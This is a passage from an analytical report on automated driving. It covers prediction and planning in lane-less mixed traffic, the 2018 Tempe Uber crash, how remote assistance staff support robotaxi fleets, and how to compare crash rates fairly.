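Training on HetroD itself brought MTR's overall error down to 0.44, but that test used the same six sites as the training. When Chen and colleagues tested the model on sites it hadn't seen, the error rose to 1.17. Changing the time of day made almost no difference. A company that drives in Taipei would therefore be unwise to assume that data from a few junctions covers the rest of the city, let alone a different city such as Chennai.

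### MotoVerse and its surprising result

Paturkar and colleagues seem at first to contradict HetroD. In their clips, prediction errors were slightly lower where road users ignored the lanes.

Sixteen riders recorded more than 50 hours of video, each using one forward-facing camera. The dataset's 949 clips contain over 31,000 surrounding vehicles, including more than 16,000 motorised two-wheelers. In the trajectory test, models used half a second of a vehicle's movement to predict its position in the image over the next 1.5 seconds. The best model, SGNet, had an average error 45% lower than a baseline that kept each vehicle at the same spot in the image.

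Weak lane discipline reduced SGNet's size-adjusted error by about 4% and the baseline's by about 5%. Vehicles moved less in these clips, so error fell even for the baseline, which doesn't predict anything. An error of 30 centimetres that would be trivial on a motorway can still matter a great deal in such traffic, where it may be most of the space between a car and a scooter.

In a second test, models had to predict what the motorcycle carrying the camera would do, such as turn, change lanes or stop. After seeing the first fifth of a manoeuvre, the best conventional model was right 51% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing "left turn". Two models that combine vision and language did much better after further training on these clips, and one reached 86% when it saw the whole manoeuvre, but neither beat the best conventional model after seeing only the first fifth.

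Lane changes were especially hard to classify. The strongest models of each kind mostly labelled them as riding straight on or got the direction wrong. From a motorcycle, a lane change is a small sideways shift that looks much like ordinary riding. These percentages don't transfer directly to a car that detects a motorcycle from outside, because the cues are different.

### Planners that kept their lane and hit people from the side

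A planner decides what the car does once the software has estimated where other road users are going. Chen and colleagues ran two rule-based planners on 4,420 scenarios from HetroD and compared the results with those on nuPlan, a standard benchmark with more orderly traffic. One planner, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The other, PDM-Closed, simulates several candidate paths and picks the one with the best score.

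| Measure | IDM, nuPlan | IDM, HetroD | PDM-Closed, nuPlan | PDM-Closed, HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Progress along the route | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Lane score | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Time to collision within limits | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| At-fault collision rate | 1.6% | 7.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |

PDM-Closed kept its lane almost as well as before, but its at-fault collision rate was nearly seven times as high. Its rate of sideways collisions with pedestrians and two-wheeler riders was 2.2%, compared with 0.4% for frontal ones. For IDM, the rates were 3.1% and 0.8%.

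The time-to-collision score barely changed, so it evidently missed much of this danger. If a scooter is level with the car and travelling at the same forward speed, the ordinary formula gives no sign of danger, even if the scooter is half a metre to the side and drifting towards the car at 0.25 m/s. At that rate the two will touch in 2 seconds.

The true rates for real cars could be lower, because the recorded road users replayed their original paths and never reacted to the car, whereas a real rider would often brake or move over. The overall scores are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues switched off the penalty for leaving the road. They did this because the planners stuck to the map's centre lines and would have incurred the penalty too often on narrow streets. They also tested only rule-based planners, so the results don't show how a planner trained on such traffic would do.

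Progress fell as well, and caution can make it fall a great deal further. Suppose scooters cross the car's path at random, on average one per second, and the car won't go until it has a gap of T seconds. With q as the number of scooters per second, the average wait is:

wait = (e^(qT) − qT − 1) / q

A car that needs a 2-second gap waits about 4 seconds, one that needs a 4-second gap waits about 50 seconds, and one that needs a 6-second gap waits more than six minutes. Real riders bunch up and sometimes give way, so actual waits would differ. But a modest increase in the safety margin can turn a brief wait into a blocked junction, and drivers behind may then squeeze past on both sides. A planner that accepts shorter gaps moves sooner but relies on riders to make room.

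### Steering by the neighbours

When there is no usable lane, a car can calculate one from the vehicles around it. *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (Khound and Chakraborty, 2026) presents such a method, which the two developed at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay with funding from Honda Cars India.

The controller estimates a limit on the left and another on the right, then aims for the middle:

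virtual lane centre = (left limit + right limit) / 2

Each limit is a weighted average of the neighbours' sideways positions, with an allowance for vehicle width and clearance. Nearer vehicles count for more, and the road edge counts as another neighbour. Ignoring the road edges, suppose one vehicle's centre is 3 metres to the left of the car's and another's is 2 metres to the right. With an allowance of 1.5 metres, the limits are 1.5 metres to the left and 0.5 metres to the right, so the car aims half a metre to the left.

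Speed comes from a braking formula:

v = √(2a(x − s))

Here a is the braking limit, s is the gap to leave at a standstill and x is the average distance to the vehicles ahead, again weighted towards the nearer ones. Averaging avoids choosing a single leader, but it can set the permitted speed too high. If a motorcycle is 3 metres ahead and a car is 6, x is 4 metres. With a braking limit of 3 m/s² and a standstill gap of 1 metre, the permitted speed is about 15 km/h. The car needs 3 metres to stop from that speed, which would use up all the space behind the motorcycle if it were stationary.

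A second layer is supposed to catch such problems. Every tenth of a second, it simulates the next second for many combinations of steering and acceleration, with the neighbours keeping their speed and heading. It rejects any path on which the car would overlap one of them. Among the rest, it favours paths that keep more distance from vehicles and road edges, stay close to the first layer's commands and avoid jerky changes. If no path is acceptable, the car falls back on the first layer, which does not check for collisions in this way.

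Khound and Chakraborty simulated a one-way road 10 metres wide with ten neighbouring vehicles travelling at about 30 km/h. In the 10-second run they present, the car had no collisions. They describe the wider results as promising but give no collision rate or comparison with another controller.

The settings also suit traffic that moves at a similar speed. The speed formula includes only vehicles within 7 metres ahead, but a car braking at 3 m/s² from 30 km/h needs 11.6 metres to stop. The second layer covers only the next second, during which the car travels about 8 metres. A parked lorry would be a much harder test of the method than ten vehicles moving at a similar speed to the car. Khound and Chakraborty plan to use a more realistic simulator next and to add two-way traffic.

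### The supervising driver's work

A driver supervising a Level 2 car in such traffic may have to correct it every few minutes, rather than wait months for an error. In the missed-error model, the system makes more critical errors per mile, but the driver has good reason to keep watching and may miss a smaller share of them. Over-trust is then less of a concern than whether the system is useful, since constantly deciding whether to intervene may be more work than driving manually.

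Warnings have a similar problem. Suppose 100 vehicles an hour pass very close to the car, the system wrongly warns about 10% of them, and a real danger arises once every ten hours. The driver in Chennai will hear 100 false warnings for each genuine one, and she isn't being careless if she stops paying attention to them. On a road with ten close passes an hour, the same error rate would produce one false warning an hour.

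Drivers also communicate through their driving. A driver who wants to merge may sound the horn, edge forward and see whether the next rider gives way. If the system brakes at that moment to restore its following distance, others will probably assume it is yielding.

The driver can press the accelerator, which in many cars overrides the cruise control's braking. Like the Porsche commuters, she would often be overriding a system that was working as designed. After doing this hundreds of times when the braking was pointless, she may also do it when the braking is necessary. Or she may switch the system off and lose whatever protection it offered.

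This account of the driver is mostly inference. The field studies of Level 2 drivers described earlier come mostly from North America, so they can't show how often Indian drivers override their systems or leave them off. Sales figures wouldn't show this either, because a buyer may pay for driver assistance as part of a package and never use it.

### Takeovers and the voice assistant

None of the takeover experiments described so far was designed to reproduce traffic like Chennai's. Drivers would probably need longer to find a gap among weaving motorcycles than they did in Munich. But those gaps open and close faster, and the lower speeds leave more time to stop, so the motorway results are not enough to predict takeover times in this traffic.

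*Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, an Indian–British experiment by Mahajan, Large and colleagues, tested whether conversation would keep people alert in monotonous conditions. It used a simulator in Nottingham with British roads and deliberately sparse traffic, so it doesn't fill the gap in evidence on unstructured traffic.

Twenty-four people completed two drives each, with about 25 minutes of automated driving per drive. On one drive, a voice assistant spoke to them at least every three minutes about the traffic, the route, their calendar or music. An experimenter triggered its recorded messages. Near the end, the car prompted the driver to take over shortly before roadworks at the side of the road.

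The modelled takeover time was 39% shorter with the assistant. Mahajan and colleagues counted a takeover as complete when the driver's eyes were on the road, hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, so the figure does not measure the quality of the first manoeuvre. Drivers also rated themselves less sleepy just before the request, at 5.5 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.8 without the assistant. Six people nodded off briefly without it, and none did with it.

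Part of the benefit may have come from what the assistant said. A few minutes before the request, it told drivers about a pedestrian crossing ahead, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the assistant's company.

Around the takeover, however, drivers with the assistant spent 0.7% of their looking time on the rear-view mirror, compared with 3.6% without it. The difference hardly matters on an empty British road, but drivers in Chennai need their mirrors to see scooters coming up from behind. In that traffic, an assistant might help more by announcing a motorcycle on the left than by offering music, provided it doesn't talk all the time.

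### What designers could change

Restricting a feature to suitable roads is the simplest answer, and makers already do it for hands-free driving. It keeps the system away from situations it can't handle, and it doesn't depend on the driver's judgement. But the Chennai road might pass a simple map check, since it is a divided main road with several lanes. A car could also measure how many vehicles are straddling the lines or sharing a lane, and withdraw the feature when there are too many. That would cause more handovers, and people who drive mainly in the city would pay for a feature they could rarely use.

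Retuning the thresholds is easier. A cruise control that followed at 1.2 seconds, like the median Chennai car, would leave less room for riders to cut in and would annoy its driver less. But local drivers' habits aren't evidence that a gap is safe. A driver who needs a second to react, as even the low-trust Volvo drivers did, would use up most of the 1.2 seconds. A system tuned to give fewer false warnings also tends to miss more dangers, unless better sensors or predictions improve the trade-off.

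The case for local training data is the best documented. It cut MTR's errors sharply even at Taiwanese sites that the model hadn't seen, though some of that improvement came from the switch to drone recordings. However, the model trained on HetroD did poorly on Waymo's scenes, scoring 26.49. A maker would probably have to train on both kinds of traffic and collect the local data with the sensors that its cars carry. Better predictions also wouldn't fix a planner that always keeps to the centre line.

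A system that warns but doesn't steer leaves the driver to negotiate with other road users, and its mistakes don't steer the car into anyone. This seems attractive where vehicles have so little space beside them. However, it doesn't help a driver who misses the warning, and the false-alarm problem is worst in this traffic. A warning that relied on predicting manoeuvres as early as the MotoVerse models did would often be wrong.

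Makers could also keep the steering assistance but give the driver more control over it. The system could accept small corrections without switching off, as some already do, so that the driver can move over for a motorcycle while the system still helps with speed. But the driver and the system would then both be steering, and a driver who isn't sure which is in control may do too little or push against the system. In traffic this dense, it would probably be better to leave the steering to the driver and keep automatic emergency braking as a backup, at least until someone has compared these options on the same streets.

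## Safety operators on board and remote staff

A company that runs its own driverless cars can choose, train and monitor the people who supervise them, and limit their hours. A carmaker can do little of this with its customers, so safety operators, the employees who ride in test vehicles, should supervise better than private owners. In 2018, however, a trained operator in Tempe, Arizona, missed a pedestrian whom an attentive driver would probably have seen in time.

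### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with one operator at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

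| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Approaches through a bend | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian about 107 m ahead, but never classifies her as one | Still looking down |
| 3.9 s | Leaves the bend, about 74 m away | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for a second | Looks up about a second before impact |
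| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Starts to steer |

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward where she kept her phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds.

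The Uber operator had completed at least three weeks of training, and Uber's course covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. She had driven the route 73 times with the automation on, and those uneventful trips may have led her to trust the car too much. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and impairment as factors, though nobody tested her for drugs or alcohol.

Uber had also made the car depend on the operator more than necessary. Its engineers had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber's software would not brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't prevent.

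Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave the driver a tablet for logging and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. If two people each missed one hazard in ten and their lapses were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. In practice, their lapses are not independent, because both trust the same software and one of them is often looking at a screen. Still, a second person discourages distraction, since few people would watch a television show at work with a colleague beside them.

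Uber could have caught the habit earlier, because it already had the video. Supervisors rarely reviewed it, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. With so few checks, the true number was probably higher.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed that December under different rules.

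| | Before the crash | After it |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Check on attention | Occasional review of video | A live camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Top test speed | 45 mph (72 km/h) | 25 mph (40 km/h) |

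The NTSB thought the second operator and the live camera "begin to address" the oversight failures. The camera measures only gaze, so it has the same weakness as the systems in private cars, but a report to a supervisor deters inattention more than a chime alone. Two hours is still a long time to monitor a system that rarely makes mistakes.

### Taking the operator out

A crash-free record with operators on board isn't enough to justify removing them, since they may have prevented crashes. The company has to review every intervention and work out, usually by simulation, what the car would have done without it.

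It also needs a lot of miles. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of testing, after a million miles without a necessary intervention, the rate could still be as high as three per million. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so at that rate a fleet of their size would need an intervention a dozen times a week, with nobody on board to make it.

Companies can move human supervisors out of the car and still have them watch it. Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, usually in the front passenger seat, where they had no steering wheel. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the cars were driving with no monitor inside. According to Futurism, the news site Electrek reported that Tesla seemed to be having employees follow each robotaxi in a second car for the whole trip.

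Someone in a following car can see a robotaxi drift or stop in a bad place, and can reach it quickly. But she sees the road ahead later than a person on board would, the robotaxi blocks part of her view, and she can't grab its wheel. Even with a remote stop button, she could not be relied on to stop the robotaxi in time if a pedestrian stepped out. An empty driver's seat is therefore a poor indicator of how much human supervision a service still uses.

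### How a car asks for help

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Most of them described some form of remote assistance, in which a person advises the car while it drives itself. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff can advise Aurora's driverless lorries in situations such as an unusual road closure, but cannot steer or brake. If nobody answers, the lorry is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

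Motional's letter to Markey describes a typical case. A car picking up a passenger encounters unfamiliar traffic controls, detects its own uncertainty and stops. It sends the remote centre a view of the scene and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the suggestion only if it calculates that the way is clear.

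Waymo's agents work from a common pool. The software sends each request to a free agent with the right certificate, who returns to the pool after answering. According to Waymo's letter, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. In one of the company's examples, a car delayed taking a path an agent had suggested because it had detected a cyclist about to ride into that path.

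All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) casts doubt on this, citing an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car wrong information.

A car can check for itself whether a cyclist or other obstacle is in its path, whatever the agent says. It can't so easily check an answer about how to interpret a scene, because it requested help when its own software couldn't settle the question. If the software can't determine whether a school bus is loading children and the agent says it isn't, the car has little basis for rejecting that answer. The companies' assurance is therefore more convincing for collisions than for traffic rules.

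An agent also starts with very little situation awareness, much like a fallback user who has just looked up from a phone. Waymo says its agents answer within seconds. That may be enough time to answer a narrow question, such as whether an object is a bag, but probably not to judge how a whole junction is about to change.

### Remote driving and delay

Tesla goes further than the others, stating in its letter that remote staff may drive the car directly as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). They do this to move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it. Staff can also "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards.

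Waymo has a similar but narrower system, in which a specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, Waymo had never used this outside training.

Tesla's arrangement can still count as Level 4 if the car always stops safely by itself and the person only moves it afterwards. If the person had to take over because the car couldn't stop safely, the system would be Level 3 under SAE's definitions.

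Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice, because a remote driver sees the road slightly late and her commands reach the car late. At 10 mph, a car covers about 2.2 metres in half a second. The figures in the table also include one second for the person to react and are based on braking at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance covered in a half-second delay | Total distance to stop |
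|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 0.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 2.2 m | 9 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 6.7 m | 43 m |

At 10 mph the delay accounts for about a quarter of the stopping distance, and the car's own emergency braking might still help. So Tesla's speed cap looks sensible, although the company didn't tell Markey how long its delays are.

Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The companies gave different answers about delay and many other subjects.

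| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | Shift | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours | No figure |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest | Nevada | No figure | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Advise | United States | No figure | 200 ms |
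| Tesla | Advise, nudge, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | 7.5 hours of active work | No figure |
| Waymo | Advise, and in rare cases creep at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | About 9 hours | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | United States | No figure | 333 ms at worst |

When a remote agent advises a car, the network usually adds less delay than the agent's response time. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves 0.75 metres during a network delay of 150 milliseconds and 1.25 metres during one of 250 milliseconds. If the agent takes 5 seconds to look and answer, the cyclist moves 25 metres. The difference in network delay between Waymo's American and Philippine centres therefore matters much less than whether the car checks the scene again before it acts. A fast connection would not have helped when a bus put out its stop sign while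 the agent was typing.

Shift lengths may matter more. Aurora's 12-hour shifts are three times as long as Uber let its operators spend in the driver's seat after the Tempe crash. The jobs differ because a remote assistant handles separate requests and can leave the desk between them. But a night shift with few requests starts to resemble the vigilance experiments, and a shift with many requests is tiring in a different way. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work.

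### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes about 70 Waymo agents as overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) confirms that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any given time, including the team that handles crashes and emergencies. The total workforce is larger, since filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 300 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays.

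That is one person for every 43 cars. How much help they can give depends on how long each request takes:

requests per car per hour = (people × 60 / minutes per request) / cars

If each request takes one minute, 70 agents can answer 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per car. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every agent is always busy and can answer every type of request. Waymo certifies agents separately for different types of requests, so the real capacity is lower.

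The same numbers put an upper limit on the help rate, which Waymo won't disclose. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, while the cars complete over 400,000 trips and four million miles. That comes to at most about 1.8 minutes of staff time per trip, or 11 seconds per mile.

With 70 remote agents for 3,000 cars, at most 70 cars can have an agent's attention at once, so people can't be secretly driving them all. But requests for help could still be common. If each took 10 seconds, the same staff could answer about one per mile. A comment posted by Human Progress, a website about technological and social progress, therefore goes too far in taking the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input.

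### When many cars ask at once

Averages also don't show what happens when many requests arrive at once. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars normally sends a request every two hours. That is 25 requests a minute, well below the 70 a minute that the 70 agents can answer. If a problem in one city then causes each of 1,000 cars there to send an extra request about every 13 minutes, the total rises to about 100 a minute, which is more than the agents can answer.

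The queue now grows by 30 requests a minute. After half an hour, it holds 900, and a new request waits about 13 minutes for an agent. Even if the trouble ends then, the agents need another 20 minutes to catch up. A real queue could grow faster, because cars waiting in traffic block other cars, which may then also ask for help.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over.

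If all 7,000 crossings had each needed one minute of an agent's time, 70 people could have done the work in 100 minutes. The total was manageable, then, but the requests came too close together. (The figure of 70 dates from two months later, so the number on duty that night may have been different.)

In its account of a city hearing, the local transportation authority, SFCTA, says staff or emergency crews had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. It also says the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city.

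SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. The larger figure may be a count of stops rather than cars. Axios also notes that mobile networks failed in the power cut, so some cars may have been unable to reach an agent.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two overlap, but the distinction is useful because it was reasonable for each car to stop and request help, and the trouble came from hundreds doing so at once. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to work out which to free first. That is difficult for agents who handle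 one car's request at a time.

Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive, since most of them would have nothing to do on other days. It would be cheaper to have one supervisor who knows that a district has lost power tell every car there to treat the traffic lights as four-way stops, or keep cars out of the district. Waymo is doing something similar by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with unlit signals more decisively. It also told the city that it has set up a kind of triage for urgent problems.

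Fewer checks also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Waymo introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small. Whether Waymo can safely drop them depends on how often agents corrected the car at a dark traffic light, and the company hasn't published that number.

### The dispute over help rates

None of the seven companies told Markey how often their cars get help. May Mobility argued that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo and Tesla called them trade secrets. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the companies withhold the figures because releasing them would make clear "how not-capable these systems really are".

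The companies have a point that counts of remote help requests are hard to compare. A cautious car that requests help with every plastic bag may be safer than one that never does, and Waymo's count would include all the requests that its cars resolve before anyone answers. Motional's one published statistic is that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. That suggests its cars have got better at going around obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

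But this is a reason to publish better figures rather than none. The public would learn most from how long cars wait for an answer on a bad day, how often answers change what the car does, and how often they are wrong. Waymo already measures its agents' accuracy and speed, and could publish both without revealing how its software works.

Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, objects to the "gotcha" tone of the debate and thinks people should treat the partnership between humans and automated cars as normal. That seems fair, since it is sensible for an automated system to request human help when its confidence is low, and this becomes a scandal mainly when a company implies that it never happens. But accepting the partnership as normal is also a reason to inspect it as closely as any other part of the car.

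### Staff in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and no other company in Markey's survey uses staff abroad. Markey's office objects that these agents don't need a US driving licence, that their connection is slower and that foreign laws may apply to the data. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Republican congressman Buddy Carter has also raised concerns.

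Waymo replies that its overseas staff hold Philippine licences, train on local American road rules, take drug tests and recertify every six months. Only US staff handle crashes and emergencies. Waymo also says that network routing affects delay more than distance does, and its two US centres do have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office answers that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer. Both are right, but the extra tenth of a second is small compared with the time a person takes to think, as the cyclist example shows.

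The lack of a US licence is a better objection, because questions about meaning often depend on local rules. A driver from Manila may never have had to stop for an American school bus. However, a US licence is only rough evidence of such knowledge, and a specific test on school buses would be better. Markey's report raises the question of whether the agent in the school-bus case held a US licence but doesn't answer it. Comparing the centres' error rates on the same types of request would show whether location makes any difference.

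### Four sets of rules

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. This role is essentially remote assistance with legal duties. A separate ordinance, in force since December 2025, covers remote driving.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company licensed as operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey when the car has no user-in-charge on board. The Act leaves most of the detail, including any staffing requirements, to later regulations.

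According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. At the earlier ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need about 1,000 operators on duty, 14 times as many as Waymo has.

California regulates remote assistants and their training. Nuro says in its letter that the state's motor vehicle department reviews remote assistants based in California and adds them to the company's permits. Zoox cites a state rule on how to train them in its own letter. A California law also covers how driverless cars must deal with emergency crews, including electronic boundaries that keep the cars away from a scene.

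A fixed ratio of remote staff to cars is easy to inspect, but it soon becomes outdated as cars improve, and it penalises a company whose cars seldom need help. A general duty to respond adapts better but leaves a regulator little to check before something goes wrong. A limit on waiting times would combine some of the advantages of both, provided it also applied during a power cut. A company could meet it with more staff, better software or fewer cars on the road.

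The United States has no federal standard for remote staff. Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on a bill covering the staff's location, qualifications and network delay, along with reporting duties. Cummings had already called for regulation after the power cut, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, proposes that regulators should know exactly what a remote helper can authorise, how the company logs those decisions and how fast it can withdraw the helper's authority. Tesla's speed cap, which the company set for itself, is the kind of limit he means.

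### Cars with no wheel or pedals

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards. Tesla may have treated some of those standards as not applying to the car. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000.

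In a car without manual controls, a safety operator on board can at most press a stop button. That helps when the car should stop, but not when it has already stopped on a level crossing or in front of a fire engine. A company can still test the same software with an operator in a car that has a steering wheel, though the two vehicles may brake and steer differently.

The greater change is in how a stuck car gets moved. San Francisco's emergency crews moved at least two Waymo cars themselves during the power cut, and an officer who can get in and drive needs no help from the company. She couldn't drive a Cybercab herself, so she would have to rely on a remote driver, a plug-in controller if Tesla supplies one, or a tow truck. Remote driving at up to 10 mph, which Tesla now describes as a last resort, may therefore become a routine way to recover such cars. It also needs a working mobile network,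 which San Francisco didn't reliably have that night.

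## What crash records show

Crash records are the most direct way to check whether people and automation together drive more safely than people alone. But much of the published evidence is either crash counts that nobody can convert into rates, or rates that cover different kinds of roads and crashes.

### What a fair comparison needs

A crash count means little without the number of miles driven. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated systems at Level 2 or above, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) could calculate crash rates only for Waymo in their IIHS preprint, *Rise of the machines*, because other driverless operators publish little or no mileage data.

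Crash rates per mile also have to be compared on similar roads. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, notes that interstates carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes. The crash rate per mile on interstates was therefore about a third of the rate on other roads, so a system used mainly on interstates will look safe even if it prevents no crashes.

A fair comparison of driverless and human crash rates must count the same kinds of crashes. Until June 2025, driverless operators had to report any physical contact. Human drivers typically have to report damage to the police only when it exceeds roughly $1,000, and they often don't report even that. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that police never heard about over half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries.

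A collision between two cars is one crash but two crash involvements, and a fleet's record counts involvements. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. That figure counts crashes, so comparing a fleet's involvements with it would make the fleet look worse than it is.

Finally, there have to be enough miles. The 3/n rule from the discussion of testing works for miles as well. If a fleet's true rate is r events per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is:

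P(no events) = e^(−rn)

If a fleet averages r events per mile, its chance of having none in n miles falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a fleet with no events in n miles probably has a rate below 3/n. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives the US traffic death rate as 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022 and between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At the 2022 rate, a fleet would have to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than average. At a rate of 1.1, it would need about 273 million.

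Even a much safer fleet could easily fail that test. A fleet with half the 2022 death rate would still have a 78% chance of at least one death in 224 million miles. It would need about 1.5 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its death rate was below that of human drivers. Researchers therefore mostly compare injuries, airbag deployments and police-reported crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

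### Partial automation on top of crash avoidance

Cars with partial automation usually also have automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when a car drifts out of its lane. A Level 2 car may therefore crash less often than an older car because of features that work even when the driver is steering.

IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), tried to separate these effects using insurance claims. Cicchino reports that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. BMWs with the same features had 13% fewer claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction for either make.

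Cicchino later found that BMW's emergency braking was better on cars with adaptive cruise control, because on those cars it used a camera as well as radar. The better braking may explain some or all of the larger reduction.

A more basic problem is that the claims data don't show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was on. IIHS explains that many minor low-speed collisions could therefore hide a benefit on motorways.

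Cicchino used police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She included only crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane, the types that partial automation might prevent. She took mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the state, the model year and the driver's age and sex. The table compares cars that had partial automation and crash avoidance with cars that had crash avoidance alone. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes per mile, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

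| Crashes | Motorway-type roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph (56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

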